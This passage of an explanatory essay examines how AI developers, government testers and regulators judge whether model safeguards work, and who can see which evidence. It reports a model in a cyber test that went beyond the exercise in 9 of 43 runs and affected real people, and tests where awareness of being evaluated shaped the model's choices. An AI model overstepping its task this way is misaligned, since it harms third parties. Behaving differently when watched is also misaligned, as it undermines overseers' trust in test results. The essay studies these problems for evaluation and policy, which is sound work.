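The experts in the survey judged whether a measure would work if the law required it, the developer carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. Those are generous assumptions, particularly for usage policies, where enforcement is most of the difficulty. Only about 8% of the experts, or six people, worked in industry. The experts also had little evidence about real misuse on which to base their opinions. The survey is good evidence of what specialists wanted in 2024, but it provides little evidence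 of how much harm any measure prevents.

### Who can see the evidence?

Whether the safeguards are sufficient looks different to a developer, a government tester and a university researcher, because they have access to different facts.

| Party | What it can examine | What it usually can't examine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model with and without safeguards, customers' conversations, its own decisions on bans | What people do with an answer outside its service |
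| Government tester, such as AISI | A model with safeguards off, often before release, if the developer agrees | Customers' conversations |
| Invited evaluator, such as SecureBio | Versions of the model with different safeguards, for a limited time | Records of enforcement |
| Researcher without an agreement | The public product, published reports and open-weight models | A closed model without its filters |
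| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | The developer's risk report and technical file, and more on request | Problems it doesn't know to ask about |

The developer knows the most about its model, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Anthropic itself ran most of its tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Outside testers have less information, but some of their findings have changed developers' conclusions.

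In one such case, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its report on 4 August. In September, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", saying it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behave in hacking tests. Those disclosures probably included this one.

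The incident also shows that giving testers more access carries risk. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time, but it no longer does so by default.

Time limits what an invited tester can find. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November. That was enough time to find one weak layer and check the repair, but it would have been too short to discover that monitoring misses a scam spread over two months.

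Outsiders can check testing much more easily than enforcement. If a developer reports that its model refuses 98% of requests for help with a scam, a researcher can often write similar requests and see what happens. If the developer reports that it bans scammers promptly, a researcher would need to see the accounts it did not ban to check the claim, and those contain private conversations. A regulator could in principle ask for a sample with the names removed. Until one does, the public has to judge usage policies mostly by what developers say about them.

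### Reassurance or protection?

Sceptics think that much of this material exists to reassure people. They can point out that the developer chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, interprets the results and writes the report. If the developer never says in advance what result would count as a failure, it can present any result as a pass.

In Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.2, for example, expert teams used the model for 16 hours on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in one group and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second biological threshold, which concerns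 new weapons.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but objects that nobody knows what higher number would have changed it. He describes the company's assessments as "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. He worries that each model does slightly better than the last, and that a method based on overall impressions may miss the model that finally matters.

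OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is clearer about which results the company considered relevant. It separates the tests that bear on the High threshold for biology from those that bear on Critical, and labels others as merely informational. But knowing which tests count doesn't tell readers what the pass mark is.

A second complaint is that developers disclose a problem without saying how much it matters. In 43% of one set of Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers know to trust the results less, but they don't know how much less, or even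 whether the model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test.

Those who think the system works can point to measurable improvements. Anthropic's first classifiers, for example, stopped most of the machine-written jailbreaks that worked on an unprotected model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when someone asks an agent to help commit fraud or plan violence, and refuses fewer harmless requests. There is also evidence that the tests are not just for show, since SecureBio's finding led OpenAI to change its model less than two weeks before launch.

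But these results measure how hard it is to misuse a particular model, not whether less harm happens, which is what matters to the public. Suppose a developer blocks 10,000 attempts to write scam letters, and 7,000 of them then succeed on an open-weight model that writes equally good letters. The developer has prevented at most 3,000, but it can't tell this from its own records, which show 10,000 blocked attempts and not what people did after they left.

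The size of this gap depends on what else the blocked person can use. A scammer has many alternatives, so a high block rate is weak evidence that people are losing less money. Someone who needs an ability that only one or two closed models have can't switch so easily, so blocking that person probably does reduce the danger, at least until other models catch up. But this kind of misuse is so rare that the benefit would be almost impossible to see in statistics. Scam losses are common enough to count, but a developer would need figures from banks and police to learn whether its safeguards had reduced them.
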